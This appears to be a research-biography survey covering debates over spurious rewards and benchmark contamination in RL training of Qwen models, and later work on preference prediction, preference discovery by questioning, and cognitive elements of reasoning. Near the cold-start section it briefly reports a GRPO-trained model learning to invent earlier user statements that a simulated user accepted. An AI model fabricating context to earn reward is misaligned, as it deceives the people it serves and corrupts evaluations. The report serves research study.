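Wu and colleagues' main objection was that Qwen had been trained on the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated questions. On a benchmark published after the model's release, it completed none of the questions and answered only 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data.

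Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a test that could not have leaked because its arithmetic problems, with up to 20 steps, were randomly generated. The answers are often long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems.

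With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave small gains at best, which faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. On MATH-500, though, the same researchers reproduced the original result, in which random rewards improved Qwen but gave Llama little or no benefit.

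They also accept a version of the clipping account. They think clipping strengthens likely tokens, and that on MATH-500 the likely tokens are memorized answers. They found that Qwen's answers to MATH-500 changed much less during training than its answers to the arithmetic problems, which they interpret as a sign of memorization.

Shao and colleagues have some evidence against pure recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known benchmark problems, which would make a memorized answer wrong. But when they reworded the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code, so it seems to have learned a method that it uses mainly on familiar-looking questions. The arithmetic test cannot settle the question either, because long calculations leave little room for choosing a better method. The 2025 AIME questions are a fairer test of maths ability, and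 most of the gains from spurious rewards disappeared there too. Shao and colleagues suggest that these new questions were further from what Qwen had learned in pretraining, which is close to Wu and colleagues' position.

### Is clipping strong enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Their paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with settings based on the original study and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. By their calculation, the unclipped part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

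That calculation is less decisive than it looks because it compares the sizes of the two effects but ignores their directions. With random rewards, the unclipped part points in each direction equally often, so it averages out. A much smaller push that always favours likely tokens could build up over hundreds of steps.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are a more serious problem for Shao and colleagues. Scores often rose with clipping turned off and sometimes fell with it on. Chen and colleagues concluded that clipping makes the model's output less varied and keeps training stable, but doesn't itself improve the answers. Shao and colleagues had also seen some unclipped runs succeed, but attributed them to chance. Both teams found large differences between runs, so a few more runs by either team could change the conclusions.

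Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen maths models, in a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply after about step 150 as the updates became too large. The model also improved with clipping. The team takes this as evidence that leaked questions do not explain the gains, but the paper notes that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of earlier exposure to MATH-500.

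Their alternative explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. If a model gets n of 16 answers right, random rewards lose, on average, n(16 − n)/16 units of the push towards right answers that correct rewards would have given. That is 4 units when 8 answers are right, but only 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it does not explain why they improve, because in the same calculation random rewards give an average push of zero towards right answers, however strong the model is.

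### What other researchers took from it

The practical advice in *Spurious Rewards* does not depend on which explanation is right. Many RLVR papers had tested their methods only on Qwen models, where almost any reward seemed to work. The ICML summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. If a new reward does no better than a random one, the gain is little evidence of the new reward's value. The talk slides add that researchers need to know what data a model was trained on, which is public for OLMo but not for Qwen.

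In *Mirage or Method?* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues, a separate group, linked such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi set out three explanations for the gains from spurious rewards and considered the question open.

Their survey also shows how unusual the Qwen result is. They measure how informative a faulty checker is by subtracting from 1 the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. A coin toss makes each error half the time, so it scores 0, and theory predicts no learning in any particular direction. Two of the surveyed studies, one on programming and one on maths, tested rewards that scored 0 and found no learning.

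Another study in the survey used a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the same word in their test of code reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at maths.

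## Personal preferences and the structure of reasoning, 2025 to 2026

Since 2024 Li has also been a visiting researcher at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, working on social alignment, advised by Asli Celikyilmaz. Li's papers from 2025 onwards turn to personalization, which means adapting a model's reasoning or answer to what a particular user or community prefers. Li has worked on how a model can learn those preferences from what people approved of in the past, by asking them, and by comparing them with other people.

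### Predicting what a community likes

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) present a model that predicts which of two comments on a Reddit post has the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes). They chose votes because people who rate text for researchers may pick the respectable option. For instance, raters may approve of *Planet Earth* as relaxing television when they would rather watch *Love Island*.

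The method follows a theory from cognitive science that people judge things on several attributes and weigh them differently in different settings. The team chose 19 attributes. Nine describe style, such as humour, politeness and length, and ten are basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as tradition, achievement and security.

Training has two stages. In the first, a large Llama model rewrites comments one attribute at a time, as in ValueScope. The team used these rewrites to train a small model for each attribute, with this loss:

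loss = −log σ(r(stronger) − r(weaker))

Here r is the small model's score for a comment, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model scores the stronger version further above the weaker one.

In the second stage, another model turns the post and comment into a vector, h, and adds a weighted sum of the attribute models' vectors:

combined vector = h + α₁h₁ + … + α₁₉h₁₉

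The weights α add up to 1 and depend on the text, so humour can have a large weight in one community and a very small one in another. As training goes on, the program leaves out the attribute part increasingly often, so the finished model can work without the 19 small models.

The team trained the model on votes from 2022, with up to 100,000 pairs of comments per community, and tested it on 45 communities. They also tested it on comments from January 2023.

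| Model | Correct predictions | Correct for January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% | not reported |
| Trained on posts and comments only | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| ValueScope | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

The 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o reported in the abstract is relative. The absolute difference is 27 points, and GPT-4o was not trained on these communities' votes. ValueScope is a fairer comparison, and PrefPalette beats it by 1.2 points. Removing all 19 attributes from PrefPalette also lowers its score by 1.2 points on average, though by 4.1 in r/humor. The drop in the last column is much larger than any of these gains, so a model like this would probably need frequent retraining.

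The weights may be more useful than the extra accuracy, because they show what each community seems to care about. Length had a high weight in r/AskHistorians, where users expect thorough answers, and supportiveness had a high weight in a forum for people raised by narcissists. But these weights are only loosely related to actual votes. In r/AskHistorians, the correlation between a comment's length and its popularity was only 0.12. The model also makes crude mistakes. In r/humor, it ranked a comment that was mostly "Hahahahahaha" above a question about a Pokémon game that users had voted higher.

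The paper was a spotlight paper at COLM 2025. Its ethics statement warns that better predictions of this kind could help someone target political messages or advertising. Such predictions could also reinforce echo chambers, since upvotes may only show what is popular locally.

### Asking the user

A community's preferences don't reliably show what one person wants, and the same person may want technical terms when studying for a medical exam but plain language in an emergency. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models discover a user's preferences by asking. Li led the project with Avinandan Bose, also of the University of Washington, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. Li's page in the dblp bibliography lists it under its first title, *Personalized Reasoning*.

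The team took 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks, which cover maths, science, medicine and social situations. Language models invented 100 users, each with a job, a personality and areas of knowledge, and wrote a list of preferences for each pairing of user and problem. Each problem went to ten users, which makes 10,000 cases. GPT-4.1 then graded how well an answer met each preference, from 1 to 5, and the team combined the grades:

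alignment = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Here g is the grade for one preference and w is its importance to the user. The importance weights add up to 1.

Each model answered under three conditions. In the baseline, it saw only the problem. In the discovery condition, it could question a simulated user for up to five turns. The user answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the oracle condition, it got the full list of preferences.

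One of the invented users is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old designer of traditional flower arrangements in Hanoi. In her problem, girls make up 60% of the students at a party, and 40% of everyone there enjoys dancing. Then 20 more boys arrive, all of them dancers, and the share of girls falls to 58%. She wants to know how many dancers there are now. Her 23 preferences include detailed explanations, visual aids, comparisons with gardening and a reassuring tone. The model in this case was Claude 3.5 Haiku.

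- **Baseline.** The model solves 0.6x = 0.58(x + 20), finds that there were 580 students at first, and gets 0.4 × 580 + 20 = 252. It then checks the result. The alignment score is 2.82.
- **Discovery.** The model asks whether Lan would like a step-by-step solution or guidance on the approach, and she replies "Step by step." Its second question only confirms the percentages in the problem. It then writes much the same solution without the check, and scores 2.56.
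- **Oracle.** The model greets Lan in Vietnamese and compares the students to flowers in a bouquet. It scores 4.06.

All three answers are correct. To compare models, the team scored discovery on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the oracle is 100. The score in Lan's case is 100 × (2.56 − 2.82) / (4.06 − 2.82), or about −21, so the questions made the answer slightly worse for her.

The case also shows how noisy the grading can be. GPT-4.1 gave the baseline answer 1 and the discovery answer 3 for practical use and connection to the real world, although both answers are plain algebra and neither mentions her work. No model could learn 23 preferences in five turns without some information about which ones tend to occur together.

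Of the 210 combinations of 21 models and ten benchmarks, 61 (29%) scored below zero. The best score was 40.3. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more usually scored higher, though this may be because better models ask more questions. When the team forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more helped with social problems but hurt in maths and materials science.

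Newer models were not reliably better. Two Gemini 1.5 models improved on all ten benchmarks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse on five. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Personalization also lowered overall accuracy, from 65.2% in the baseline to 61.8% when models had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they asked questions instead. Accuracy fell most in competition maths but improved on everyday common sense. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on maths makes models rely on a few familiar solution methods, so they cannot adapt when, say, a beginner needs a solution without calculus. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after such training. The extra instructions may also be a distraction, whatever they contain.

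The main limitation is that the users are simulated. Real people may be inconsistent, change their minds or not know what they want. The choice of relevant preferences is also uncertain. When three graduate students checked a sample of these choices, each agreed with the majority view only 61.5% of the time on average.

### Learning what to ask from other people

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (ICML 2026), Bose, Li and colleagues next tried to fix the poor questions by having a program learn from earlier users which preferences go together. "Cold start" means that the system knows nothing about a new user. Bose and Li again contributed equally.

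The method, called CAPE, first studies complete lists of preferences from many users. In its simplest form it fits a linear regression for each preference:

v = β · z + noise

Here v is how much a user wants something, such as a formal tone, z encodes the answers the user has given so far, and β holds the weights learned from earlier users. Each new answer therefore changes the predictions for everything the program has not asked about. To choose the next question, one version of CAPE calculates how much each possible question should reduce its uncertainty about the user:

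expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

After five questions, the program passes its predictions to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone, then asks the user who strongly wants one about humour and the user who strongly does not about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three of each user's preferences.

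The team compared CAPE with a Llama model that they trained to ask better questions, using GRPO, the algorithm from the Spurious Rewards study. The task is hard for reinforcement learning because choosing five of 15 possible questions allows 360,360 sequences, and the model gets only one reward at the end of each. CAPE instead learns from each preference separately.

The data came from four of the PrefDisco benchmarks, with 50 simulated users per problem. The team removed the most common preferences to make the test harder, which left each user with two to four preferences on average. In the table, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user scores 100.

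| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama, trained with GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averages 80.8 with about 12,000 parameters, compared with 68.5 for GRPO with 8 billion. On AIME, the GRPO model had learned to ask every user the same questions. Giving everyone the population's average preferences (third row) scores 75.5 without asking anything, so CAPE's five questions add only about five points. Choosing the questions well adds even less, since random questions do as well as chosen ones if the program may ask one more.

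Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing the population. Language models wrote the preferences of these artificial users, so CAPE may have learned which tastes language models tend to group together. Real people's tastes could be harder to predict, and a developer would first have to collect complete lists of preferences from many people. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the noisy or changing preferences of real users.

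They also found that a more talkative simulated user made the test unreliable. The GRPO model learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

### What reasoning is made of

PrefDisco treats personalization as a change in how a model reasons as well as how it writes. Studying that requires a way to describe reasoning, which Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) developed from cognitive science research in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. Li and Priyanka Kargupta of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign contributed equally, and Celikyilmaz, Tsvetkov and the Princeton cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths were among the advisers.

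The paper lists 28 elements of reasoning in four groups. Its running example is a child building a LEGO spaceship, which is reminiscent of Li's undergraduate work in Landau's lab.

- **Invariants** are properties that valid reasoning must have, such as consistency. The child cannot believe that a wing is both stable and about to collapse.
- **Meta-cognitive controls** choose and monitor an approach. The child decides whether to plan first or just start building, and notices when things are going badly.
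- **Representations** organize knowledge, for instance by dividing the ship into body, wings and cockpit.
- **Operations** do the work, such as checking that two bricks connect or going back after a mistake.

The team looked for these elements in reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem. The revised 2026 version of the paper covers 192,212 traces, most of them from 16 text models that each solved the same 10,597 problems. To compare people and models directly, the team had both solve another 30 problems. People recruited online thought aloud as they solved them, producing 1,346 human traces, and 15 of the models solved the same set. GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared.

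Almost every element was common in the models' traces, and most appeared more often there than in the human traces, even after an adjustment for length. People may leave some steps unsaid because they do them automatically. Awareness of the situation and of one's own abilities, however, appeared more often in people.

The first version of the paper had 54 human traces, and its abstract contrasted people's hierarchical thinking with models' shallow step-by-step chains. With the larger human sample in the revised version, hierarchical organization is more common in models, with an average score of 0.90 against 0.34 for people on a scale from 0 to 2.

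The remaining difference is in how people and models monitor themselves. People considered their goals and limits slightly more on open-ended problems than on problems with a clear procedure, while models considered theirs less. Models also checked their work much less on open-ended problems. Kargupta and colleagues note that this fits training on verifiable rewards, which teaches models to check answers where a check is possible, but they did not test that explanation.

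People's reasoning was much less coherent when they got the answer wrong, with an average score of 1.02 compared with 1.81 when they were right. In models, the difference was only 0.18, so a wrong answer can come with reasoning that looks sound. Missing checks are a better sign of error in models, because verification made up a 71% smaller share of their reasoning when they were wrong.

### Giving models a better plan

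The order of the elements also mattered. Models usually started by working towards a solution, but in successful traces they tended to pick out the relevant details first. The team turned the successful patterns into written advice for each type of problem and put it at the start of the prompt. They tested 15 models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

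| Models | All problems | Clear procedure | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, at 18.8 points. The average gain across all models and problems was 0.9 points, much smaller than the "up to 60%" in the first version's abstract. The authors think weak models struggle to follow a plan and solve the problem at the same time.

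Some of the gain on the dilemmas may come from answers becoming more like Claude Sonnet 4.5's, rather than from better reasoning. The dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the advice. The test also compared the advice only with no advice, so another detailed plan might have worked just as well.

According to the paper's list of contributions, Li wrote the section on open problems, so it is a good guide to Li's own views. Li argues that research concentrates on problems that are already formulated, while much of the difficulty in real problems is deciding which goals and unknowns matter. Li also wants training to preserve a variety of strategies, since reinforcement learning tends to narrow them. For oversight, Li proposes testing each element separately to see whether it reflects what the model computed. For example, a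 researcher could change the result of a checking step and see whether the final answer changes.

### Other work and current aims

Li also co-authored *A False Sense of Privacy*, led by Rui Xin, which found that methods for removing sensitive information from text can leave its meaning recoverable. Other papers from 2025 cover medical hallucinations, where a model states false medical information, and BLAB, a benchmark of long audio recordings that supplied some of the problems for the reasoning study.

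Li is still a PhD student in Tsvetkov's group. The 2026 cold-start paper also lists Li at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's newer AI division. Li's stated long-term goal is "socially and cognitively aligned AI systems" that support safer, more personalized and more equitable care. Li's current research questions include how a model can seek missing information with statistical guarantees of reliability, how to model a doctor's intuition, and how different social groups describe health concerns and interpret medical advice.
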